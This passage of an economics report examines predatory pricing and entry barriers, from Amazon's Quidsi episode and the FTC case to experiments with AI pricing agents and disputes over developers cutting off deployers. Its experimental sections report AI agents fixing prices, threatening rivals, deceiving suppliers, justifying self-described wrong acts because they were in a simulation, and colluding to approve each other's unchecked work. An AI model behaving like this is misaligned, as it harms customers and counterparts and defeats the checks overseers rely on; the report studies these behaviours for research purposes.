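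Quidsi's experience resembles Bolton and Scharfstein's account of start-ups that depend on investors, and it ended as Doscher's did. But Amazon may simply have been a large retailer competing hard with a popular newcomer. Replying to a separate lawsuit about advertising, Amazon (2026) said that it works to meet or beat other retailers' prices. It probably could not have recovered its losses by raising diaper prices, since supermarkets sell diapers too. It closed Quidsi in 2017, saying it had been unable to make the business profitable. However, eliminating a rival that might have grown into a general online store could have been worth far more to Amazon than any profit on diapers.

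### The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had allowed the purchase of Quidsi, sued Amazon in September 2023 together with 17 states. According to the complaint, Amazon uses software to constantly search other online stores for lower prices, and its own retail business matches any it finds to the penny. Rivals then gain no customers by discounting and, the FTC argues, learn not to try. The FTC also accuses Amazon of penalising independent sellers on its site who charge less elsewhere, by making their offers harder to find.

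Amazon's instant price matching can deter a new store whose main attraction is its price, even though it isn't aimed at a particular newcomer and Amazon need not sell below cost. A store with low prices may still survive.

The complaint also describes Project Nessie, an algorithm that predicted which products other stores would make more expensive if Amazon did so first, then raised Amazon's price and kept it high when they followed. The FTC says that Nessie brought Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit, and that Amazon switched it off during busy shopping periods when it expected more scrutiny. Amazon says that the FTC has grossly mischaracterised the tool. It says Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels, and that it ran on some products for a few years before Amazon dropped it because it did not work as intended.

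No court has yet decided who is right. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reported on 30 November that both sides had filed their final pretrial answers and that a judge in Seattle would hear the FTC's case without a jury from 29 March 2027. That date may move. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to keep it, after a California judge called a January start for that state's own case unrealistic. Sellers complain that Amazon's fees and policies have become worse since the FTC sued, according to Knox (2026), in *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, a critical commentary.

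### Does pricing software weaken the premise of *Brooke Group*?

The Supreme Court doubted that several firms could raise prices together without an agreement. Evidence from German petrol stations and online sellers' "resetting" programs weakens that doubt. If the FTC is right about Nessie, one company could predict which rivals would follow its price increases, which would address the problem of ambiguous signals. Firms also have less reason to undercut each other when rivals respond to price cuts within minutes.

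Software helps less with another problem the Court identified, the difficulty of sharing the losses. Brown & Williamson would have borne them alone, while every maker of expensive cigarettes would have gained.

The effect also depends on whether rivals can see each other's prices. They usually can in petrol retailing and online shopping. Cigarette makers' wholesale rebates and AI developers' private discounts are harder to observe. A court could reasonably find recoupment more likely when rivals can see each other's prices.

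Leslie's argument that algorithms make predatory pricing workable would not have saved the government's case against American Airlines, because a court that accepted the argument would still have asked whether the airline's prices were below cost.

### What the successful attacks had in common

Incumbents mostly succeeded against newcomers that had little money of their own. Young shipping lines, Doscher and Quidsi all gave in, while Arbuckle could rely on its coffee profits and Southwest on a large network of other routes. An AI start-up that needs new investors every year or so is more like Quidsi, while a developer with a rich parent company is more like Arbuckle.

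The fights often ended in a deal. American Sugar bought rival refineries because it could not otherwise stop them from producing. A refinery had almost no other use, so its owner, or whoever bought it after a bankruptcy, would have kept making sugar. Ships could move to another route, but shipping conferences still admitted more of the lines they fought than they drove out. American Tobacco also used price wars to buy rivals cheaply, according to work that Genesove and Mullin cite. Authorities that can block such purchases can therefore remove much of the reward for an attack, even when they cannot prove that a price was below cost.

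The incumbents also kept their losses down. The shipping conferences cut rates to particular ports, American Sugar stopped fighting in summer, and American Airlines concentrated on a few routes. Most had some protection against later entrants, such as the shipping rebates, the small number of people who knew how to run a sugar refinery, or the advantages of a large hub.

Incumbents did not need to respond quickly. American Airlines took about five months to respond to Vanguard. American Sugar waited until a refinery was working, which let it see whether the newcomer could run it. Among these incumbents, only Amazon used a fast automated response, against Quidsi, and its ability to absorb losses probably mattered at least as much. These cases don't show whether faster reactions would have deterred more newcomers.

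### Newcomers who never tried

All these cases involve a newcomer that had entered or was about to. The shipping records list 47 attempts but not the owners who considered a route and decided against it, so they cannot show how many owners the cartels deterred.

The newcomers that entered were not typical either. They presumably expected to survive or to sell out at a good price, so their results may make entry look safer than it was for everyone else. Southwest, for example, was among the strongest challengers an airline could face, and incumbents that failed to stop it might have stopped a weaker airline.

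Court cases are also a distorted sample, because someone needs the evidence and the money to sue. American victims have had little reason to try since *Brooke Group* made winning so difficult, so the lack of successful cases is weak evidence that predatory pricing is rare. Clear evidence of intent is also easier to find in the records of cartels that had no reason to hide it than in those of modern firms advised by lawyers.

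Lawsuits sometimes uncover evidence that would otherwise have stayed secret. Many of Philadelphia's independent sugar refiners sold their businesses without knowing that American Sugar owned part of Spreckels's refinery. They learned this only twenty years later, in 1912, from testimony in the government's case against American Sugar. Until then, they had good reason to think they had lost to ordinary competition.

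## How do AI agents treat rivals and newcomers in experiments?

Researchers can rerun a simulated market with only one firm's price changed and see how the others react, whereas they can't rerun the sugar wars to see how American Sugar would have treated a different newcomer. They have mostly run these experiments on rivals already in the market, so the results are only partly relevant to entry.

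In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple pricing programs compete using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries prices at random, estimates what each will earn in the long run, and gradually settles on those with the best estimates. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Prices still ended up above the competitive level, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response.

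Q-learning programs need a very long time to practise, but a language model can start from a page of written instructions, so later studies gave language models the same pricing task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer paired agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for 300 rounds. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not mention collusion.

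### Do AI agents punish a price cut?

A newcomer cannot tell from high prices alone how sellers would respond if it undercut them. They may retaliate, or they may have settled on a high price and ignore what anyone else does.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, separate the two cases by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round. They keep everything else the same, including the random numbers where possible. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but still 1.81 in the original. A rival that considers only its current profit also follows 29 to 44 per cent of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is stronger than that and the cut is unprofitable.

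Q-learning programs clearly punished rivals that cut prices. They cut their own prices by 1.3 times as much, and the rivals lost money by cutting. Of nine pricing agents that ran on a language model and written instructions, only the one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, by matching it in full. It reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and it mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Some of the other agents also wrote about price wars but never started one.

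Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour has earned the most. What a model learned depended on the rival it trained against. The table shows how each trained model behaved when it later faced a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Profit compared with ordinary competition | Response to a 10 per cent price cut | Did the cut pay? |
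|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About the same | None | No clear gain or loss |
| A rival that copied its last price | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
| A rival that kept undercutting it | 1.49 times | Matched it in full | No |

The last row describes four of nine training runs. In two of the others, the copies undercut each other until they were selling at cost or below.

A newcomer would see the same high prices and profits from both pairs in the last two rows. It could undercut the pair trained against a copying rival and keep the gain. If the pair had trained against an undercutting rival, undercutting it by 10 per cent would lose money, but a smaller cut could still pay, since cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them.

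None of the trained language models learned to start a real price war on its own. Charging well below the competitive price would have stopped the undercutting rival and earned more than matching its price. But the models tried this only 5 to 23 times in some 40,000 chances, too rarely to learn from it. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one in ten of these responses, the model learned the tactic in every run, but in three of four runs its copies used it only in situations much like those where the researchers had forced it.

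Written instructions worked better. Tran and Yu told an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut with one round at the competitive price. The agent did so, and the price cut lost money. A firm may therefore only need to write such instructions to make its agent fight newcomers. Those instructions could later be evidence against the firm, as a published pricing rule would be.

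Training can also remove retaliation. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) lower a Q-learning program's reward whenever it behaves differently after a rival's price cut than after a round without one. This greatly reduced collusion in two kinds of simulated market. A program trained this way could hardly threaten a newcomer, but it would also be slow to answer an ordinary price cut by lowering its own price, so the method has some of the drawbacks of Edlin's price freeze.

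### Driving a weaker firm out

In Tran and Yu's markets, both sellers stay to the end, so neither can gain by driving the other out. In *Algorithmic Predation*, Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025) allow firms to fail. They extend Selten's 1965 model, in which customers move only gradually towards cheaper sellers.

Three firms sell the same product for four rounds, and each starts with a demand of 1. After each round, a firm's demand rises by the amount its price was below the average, or falls by the amount it was above. A firm whose demand drops below its cost per unit leaves permanently, and the others take over its customers. If one firm charges 0.6 in each round and the other two, whose costs are 0.8, charge 0.9, the average price is 0.8. The cheaper firm therefore gains 0.2 of demand per round, and the others lose 0.1 each. After three rounds, the others' demand has fallen to 0.7, below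 their costs, so they leave and the cheaper firm is the only seller in the last round.

The researchers trained pricing programs on this market 1,200 times, keeping two firms' costs at 0.8 and varying the third firm's from 0.42 to 0.95. They then checked that no firm could gain much by changing its strategy. Four patterns appeared.

| Third firm's costs | What happens |
|---|---|
| Far below the others' | It drives out both rivals |
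| Moderately below | It drives out one rival and shares the market with the other |
| Close to the others' | All three stay |
| Far above | The other two drive it out |

The third firm, with costs of 0.51, priced close to cost at first. One rival was gone by the third round, and the two survivors then raised their prices. The programs could not set prices below their own costs, so these were attacks of the kind Edlin described, which a below-cost test would allow.

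The two firms with equal costs drove out a weak third firm without communicating. Free-riding did not stop them, probably because charging less won each firm customers as well as helping to drive out the rival. In that respect, they resemble Gilbert and Vives's incumbents more than firms that each hope the others will pay for a price war.

These results are weak evidence about a lock-out, because every firm that left had higher costs than a firm that stayed. Customers sometimes benefited, since the low prices during the fight and the removal of an inefficient firm could outweigh the higher prices afterwards. All the firms survived when their costs were close. A real newcomer would be more vulnerable than these firms, though, because it starts with few customers. In this model, a firm with costs of 0.8 and a demand of 0.85 is already close to leaving. The model also makes it easy for the remaining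 firms to recover their losses, because no new firm can enter after a rival leaves.

### Two AI sellers and a newcomer

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three ways to lower prices in a market where two agents built on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 were selling. The first added a newcomer, a simple program that set its price at random each round, around the competitive price for two sellers. The second warned the agents that somebody was monitoring the market. The third deducted damages from their profits when their prices stayed high.

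The agents received one of two sets of instructions that Garra took from Fish and colleagues. The cautious version told them to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The competitive version reminded them that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. The table gives the agents' average price in the last 50 of 300 rounds, with seven runs for each combination. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and a monopolist owning both sellers would charge 1.93.

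| Measure | Cautious instructions | Competitive instructions | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Newcomer | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The newcomer brought prices down the most, although it did not try to undercut anyone. The two agents had cautious instructions and had been charging well above the competitive price. After the newcomer arrived, they charged 23 per cent less. This was below even the competitive price for a market with three sellers, which is lower than for a market with two.

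This looks encouraging for customers, but less so for the newcomer. Under the study's demand formula, a newcomer with the same costs and appeal as the agents would earn about 26 a round by charging 1.47 if they kept charging 1.73. At the price they charged after it arrived, it would earn about 10. A newcomer with fixed costs of 15 a round that trusted the old prices would therefore enter and lose money. Baumol's theory of contestable markets depends on the old prices lasting for a while after entry, and here they did not.

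Garra's experiment does not show whether the agents were attacking the newcomer or just competing with it. The newcomer could not leave the market or react to the agents' prices, so the agents could not have driven it out. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from few runs and a single model.

### Who earns more when old and new software compete

Incumbents and newcomers may also use pricing software of different quality. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents compete against four widely used learning programs. The two sellers offered an identical product, and all customers bought from the cheaper one.

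One of their agents received a summary of recent results every 25 rounds and then decided how often to use each price. Over 2,000 rounds it earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit against each of the four learning programs, mainly by undercutting them, since they were still far from the competitive price. When such programs face only each other, they can take 100,000 to 10 million rounds to reach that price.

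An incumbent with this agent could leave a newcomer using older software with less than a third of the profits, perhaps too little to survive. But a newcomer could equally use the agent against an incumbent that had not updated its software. The advantage goes to whichever firm adapts faster, and it disappeared against some programs that used the rival's visible prices to calculate what every other price would have earned. One of these programs took 71 per cent of the profit when competing against another of the language-model agents.

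Bichler and colleagues also found that how a firm sets up its agent affects prices as much as which model it chooses. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high when they faced each other, while agents that worked from summaries drifted towards the competitive price. Agents with the full history discussed how the rival might respond in 96 to 99 per cent of their notes, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for agents that saw only summaries and could not see the rival's prices.

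These results suggest that agents would think much less about rivals when private discounts hide the real prices, as they can in AI. They would be more likely to notice and respond to a newcomer that competes on its public list price. An agent that saw the full history played against a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after losing one. The agent matched the program's price exactly from the third round on, and by the 21st round both had reached the highest price the experiment allowed. An incumbent's agent could match a newcomer's list price just as quickly.

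### Price floors and threats between vending machines

The sellers in most of these studies can communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs' competition between AI agents running vending machines, the agents can also email each other, trade goods and send money. They know their competitors are AI systems, but each agent appears under a human name and does not know which models are behind the other names. The agents can report unfair behaviour to the management.

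Andon Labs also has a separate test in which an agent runs a vending machine alone, and some press reports confuse the two. Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both present $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's result in a competition, but the leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists it as the model's average when working alone. In the Arena in July 2026, TechFeed reports, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (about $3,200). The table compares the two tests for models that have results in both.

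| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All five agents earned less with competitors around, so the agreements some of them made did not give them anything close to a monopoly. The best-known agreement came from the July game. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself.

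Arena customers nearly always buy the cheapest drink, so a machine can take its rivals' sales by undercutting them by one cent. If three machines split 90 sales evenly at $2.15, each makes a profit of $19.50. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and makes all 90 sales, its profit is $57.60 and the others make nothing until they respond.

Some agreements held for a while. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 accepted a price agreement, raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent and later noted that both partners had kept to it. It also often threatened a price war against agents that did not stay at the agreed price. In one message it wrote that it and a partner had "far deeper reserves" than a third machine, which would go broke first. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a coalition using its money against an outsider, though the target was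 an established competitor that had lowered its prices. Agents also don't always act on such threats, and most of those that wrote about price wars in Tran and Yu's study never fought one.

In the five Arena games in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Controlling a rival this way costs much less than a price war, and some deployers already depend on a competitor in this way. Fable 5 still finished behind both competitors in the Arena.

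Not every newer model followed this pattern. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that none of the three models colluded, although all of them deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games. The agents often know that they are in a simulation, and Fable 5 used this to justify actions it had called wrong. It is hard to say whether they would behave better or worse with real customers.

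### Do agents let a newcomer into the group?

Agents that form a coalition may prefer to recruit a newcomer instead of fighting it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents whose job was to check each other's work. They could not satisfy the rule they were given but earned a reward for accepting the work anyway, so they learned to accept it without checking. Cahyono then replaced one agent in each pair. If the reward was gone, the old agent often kept accepting unchecked work, while the new one never did. If the reward was still there, the two soon colluded again, even when the newcomer ran on a different model. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion every time.

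This experiment did not involve a market, and the newcomer could not threaten anyone's profits. It still suggests that AI agents may act as the shipping conferences mostly did, fighting some newcomers but admitting more than they fought. That outcome is bad for customers but does not lock anybody out. According to Cahyono, Q-learning pricing programs instead stop colluding when they meet a new rival.

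Agents reach such agreements more easily when they can talk. *Emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* reports that sellers with a chat channel in a simulated auction agreed on minimum prices and took turns making the profitable sales, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. All the models tested did this. The source is a forum post and does not cover newcomers.

### Two barriers that nobody has to intend

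AI agents also act as buyers, and the way they choose can keep newcomers out even if every seller competes fairly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, message the businesses' agents and choose an offer. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality.

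A new company with a better offer could lose to an established one whose agent answers a moment sooner. Deployers would be most exposed, since the speed of their answers depends partly on the developer that runs their model. But the bias would also help a newcomer that answers quickly, and buyers could avoid much of it by having their agents collect several offers before comparing them.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two products, two academic papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the one with the AI-written description.

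Buying agents' preference for model-written offers is a small obstacle for most newcomers, because they can pay a model to write their offers too. It would become a serious obstacle if the agents preferred text from their own developer's models and that developer limited access to those models. The models in the study are several generations old, so the preference may have changed.

### How far the results apply to entry

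None of these experiments includes a potential entrant that observes the incumbents and decides whether to enter, so none tests whether incumbents can deter entry. Pieroth and colleagues let firms leave but not enter. In Garra's experiment, the researcher adds the newcomer, and nothing the incumbents do can make it leave. Tran and Yu test retaliation directly, but in markets with two permanent sellers. In the Arena, all agents start at the same time, so none has an established position to defend.

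The experiments suggest that newcomers are more likely to face price matching than a price war. Agents that saw a rival's price could match it within a round or two, but costly price wars were rare unless researchers forced them, ordered them or gave one firm a cost advantage. Matching mainly deters newcomers whose only advantage is a lower price.

A coalition of agents looks less dependable than a single fast agent. GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own price floor immediately, and in two of the nine pairs that Tran and Yu trained against an undercutting rival, the agents ended up in a price war with each other. Public prices would reveal such cheating at once, but Sol cheated in the Arena without hiding its price. The agents would also have to share the cost of any price war they waged together, which was a problem even for cartels that could hold meetings and keep accounts.

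The agents' behaviour also changes quickly between models. Andon Labs reported occasional cartels with Opus 4.8 in May 2026, more frequent ones with Fable 5 in June and none with the newest models in September. An incumbent that replaces its model every few months will have trouble building the reputation for toughness that Kreps and Wilson described, unless it gives each new model the same instructions to fight newcomers. A newcomer can also rent the same model and rehearse its entry against it, although it would have to guess the incumbent's instructions.

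## Can model developers shut out companies that build on their models?

A deployer that rents its model depends on the supplier's continued permission to use it. The supplier can withdraw the model, limit its use, raise its price or launch a competing product, and it can do most of these things within a month.

A deployer is easier to punish than a rival developer, because a supplier that refuses to serve a deployer loses only that deployer's business. Suppose a developer earns 1 a period from supplying a start-up whose coding tool takes 3 a period in profits from the developer's own tool.

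| What the developer does | Effect on its profits per period |
|---|---|
| It keeps supplying the start-up | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| It refuses, and the start-up finds another good model | −3 |
| It refuses, and the start-up closes | 0 |

Refusing to supply a start-up is worthwhile for a model developer if the start-up has more than a one-in-three chance of closing. The developer gains even if no other start-up hears about the refusal, whereas the incumbent in Selten's chain-store model could gain from fighting an entrant only by deterring later ones.

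When computing capacity is short, a developer that refuses to serve a start-up can sell the same capacity to another customer and still earn its 1. The developer is then no worse off if the start-up survives and better off if the start-up closes. A shortage also gives the developer an innocent reason to refuse, which makes its motive hard for outsiders to judge.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let customers build products on its Claude models but forbid them to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement more narrowly bans customers from using the output to develop competing AI models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also bar customers from developing competing models.

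| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a change in list prices | 30 days | 14 days |
| Ending the contract when the customer has done nothing wrong | At any time, with 30 days' notice | Generally only by not renewing, with 30 days' notice |
| Grounds for suspending access | Breach of the usage rules, security risk, legal bar, or a large rise in the cost of supply | Breach, legal requirement or security emergency |

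A customer that loses access can recover little compensation. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension, and both companies limit most claims to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

The ban on training competing models is clearly meant to prevent distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and cheaply trains its own model on them. Anthropic's ban on competing products is harder to justify this way, because a coding tool that sends requests to Claude copies nothing. The clause does not define a competing product, and Anthropic can approve exceptions. Anthropic has sold Claude to companies whose tools compete with its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it evidently does not enforce the ban against every rival. But those companies depend on Anthropic continuing to tolerate them.

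OpenAI has similar discretion over the apps that other companies offer inside its services. Its terms for those apps allow it to remove any of them "at any time for any reason".

### Windsurf and OpenAI lose access

In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying the coding start-up Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting nearly all the capacity through which it bought Claude 3.5 and 3.7 directly. Windsurf said in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which is now Cognition's, that it had always been willing to pay and that Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry.

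Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited limited computing resources, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as outsiders knew. Anthropic had therefore acted on an expected sale.

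Windsurf kept operating. It soon found other companies to host the older Claude models and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Users who wanted the new Claude 4 models had to supply their own API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. The sale to OpenAI then fell through, and another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf. On 16 July, paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 for the first time.

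This sequence fits Kaplan's explanation better than the theory that Anthropic wanted to eliminate a rival tool, since Windsurf still competed with Claude Code when Anthropic let it offer the newer model. Even so, the episode affects other deployers. Founders and investors often hope to sell a start-up to a larger company, and a deployer negotiating a sale to one developer now risks losing access to another's models before the sale is complete.

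Anthropic enforced the contract itself two months later, when it withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety, The American Bazaar reports. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, in "direct violation" of its terms. OpenAI called its testing "industry standard". Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

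The OpenAI case shows that a supplier can find out what a customer does with its model and act on it within the contract, though OpenAI had its own models and was in no danger of closing. Newcomers also need to test their products against the leading models, and few could expect the exception that Anthropic offered OpenAI.

### Weaker answers and sudden withdrawals

A supplier can also keep selling its model but make it work less well. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic disclosed the restriction in the model's long safety document but did not tell users when it affected an answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect 0.03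 per cent of traffic.

Anthropic defended the measure as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. Critics said the company was keeping its best model for its own research while weakening it for everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that developers use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Within a day of the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible.

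The restriction was aimed at people who build models, so most deployers would not have noticed it. A deployer would struggle to detect or prove a hidden restriction aimed at its own product. It could run the same test questions on the model every week, but an ordinary update might also explain a drop in quality.

Deployers can also lose access to a model without any dispute with its developer. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and its Mythos models within days of releasing Fable 5, after the US government barred it from giving foreigners access. A company that relied on Fable alone would have had no time to prepare.

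### The dispute over subscriptions

In 2026 the main conflict between Anthropic and companies that build on Claude was about price. Customers can pay for Claude by usage, through the API, or buy a subscription for a flat monthly fee. Many subscribers connected their plans to OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents continuously. The Next Web (2026) reports that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running in April. Heavy users would have paid over five times as much for the same work at API prices.

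Early in 2026, a change on Anthropic's servers stopped OpenClaw and several other outside tools from working with Claude subscriptions, according to iFeng's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). Anthropic issued new terms in February, and in April it stopped letting subscriptions cover such tools at all. Users could still run them on Claude if they paid by usage.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the way these tools used them and had to manage its capacity. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, asked Anthropic to reconsider. Anthropic also faced allegations of copying other tools' features, according to ForkLog (2026).

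The rules then changed repeatedly. In May, Anthropic planned to give subscribers a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside agents, which they would spend at API prices, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that third-party apps would still draw on subscription limits for now. Yet Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes connecting an outside coding tool to a subscription in July and getting a warning that Anthropic would charge for each token, a small unit of text that models process.

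Anthropic's rule is now stricter for companies that sell products than for people running their own scripts. Its terms for Claude Code require these companies to use API keys and forbid them to route customers' requests through subscriptions, and Anthropic says it may enforce this without prior notice. Since October, its larger plans have included monthly API credits, which should slightly narrow the price gap for subscribers who prefer outside tools.

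### How a margin squeeze works

A developer that sells both a model and a finished tool can hurt a rival toolmaker while still supplying it with the model. In what economists call a margin squeeze, the developer charges the rival so much for the model, and its own customers so little for the tool, that an equally efficient rival cannot make a profit.

Suppose a developer charges $50 for a million output tokens, which cost it $20 to produce. The developer and a company that builds on its model both sell coding tools for $45 a month per user. Each user needs a million output tokens a month, and building and supporting the tool costs either company another $10 per user.

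| Per user, per month | Developer's tool | Rival's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $45 | $45 |
| Cost of model use | $20 | $50 |
| Other costs | $10 | $10 |
| Profit | $15 | −$15 |

The rival would lose $5 per user even if its other costs were zero. Checking whether the developer sells below cost would miss this, because the developer's tool makes a profit. A better test is whether the tool would still make a profit if the developer had to pay its own API price, and here it would not.

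The squeeze also costs the developer money. If a user chose the rival's tool, the developer would earn $30 by selling the rival the tokens, compared with $15 from its own subscriber. But it earns the $30 only while the rival keeps buying its model. If the rival is more likely than not to switch suppliers, the developer can expect less than $15 from that user and does better to win the user directly. So although easy switching protects deployers when a supplier refuses to sell to them, it can also give the supplier a reason to squeeze them.

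Anthropic's subscriptions resemble a squeeze because a heavy user could run Claude Code for a fifth of what the same work would cost in a rival tool. The resemblance is imperfect, since a flat fee works only if most subscribers use less than they pay for, and agents that run all night upset that balance. Anthropic's claim about capacity is therefore plausible, but it explains a limit on heavy use better than a limit on which tool people use. Anthropic already had usage caps that it could have applied to every tool.

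US and EU law treat margin squeezes differently. The US Supreme Court held in *linkLine* (2009) that a company with no duty to supply a rival does not break competition law by squeezing the rival's margin, as long as the company's retail price is not predatory. The European Court of Justice held in *TeliaSonera* (2011) that a margin squeeze by a dominant company can be illegal in itself.

### Ways out

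Deployers can escape the squeeze by using a cheaper model. Fortune (2026) compared the prices of a million output tokens in July.

| Model | Developer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | Anthropic | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | $0.87 |

In the worked example, a rival tool that moved from a $50 model to Kimi K3 would spend $25 per user and make a $20 profit at the same retail price. This assumes that its users accept Kimi K3 and that the model needs no more tokens to do the work. Cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks, Mozilla's chief technology officer said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A tool marketed for solving the hardest programming problems has less freedom to switch.

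The models below Fable in the table are open-weight, so no developer can cut off a deployer that runs its own copy. They come from Chinese developers, which are themselves entrants in the American market.

Few companies have taken this route so far. Fortune (2026) reports that 6.1 per cent of the AI buyers whose spending the payments company Ramp tracks paid for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. These percentages leave out companies that run downloaded models themselves. An alternative can also restrain a supplier even if few customers use it.

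Some products can switch models much faster than others. Windsurf's users choose models from a menu, so it could steer them to Gemini in days. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could move most uses to another model almost immediately, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. If an API model took six months to replace, a deployer given 30 days' notice would have no working product for about five months. A deployer can avoid this by keeping a second model tested and ready, but a start-up with a handful of engineers may not have time to do so.

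### Congress objects to the Chinese alternative

DoorDash's estimate comes from an investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. The chairmen of two US House committees published the results in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the company findings. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where one assistant handles about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main in-house model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot.

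The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones, but object to them on grounds of security and dependence. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American telephone networks before Congress set aside $5 billion to replace it. A model is harder to trace than that equipment, since companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

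The evidence on security is stronger for some uses than others. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. That matters much more for Cursor, whose customers run the code, than for a hotel-booking assistant. The chairmen also cite testers who removed most of the safeguards on Zhipu's newest open-weight model for about $4,400. Removing them makes the model more useful to hackers, but a deployer would be no safer avoiding the model, since hackers can download it anyway.

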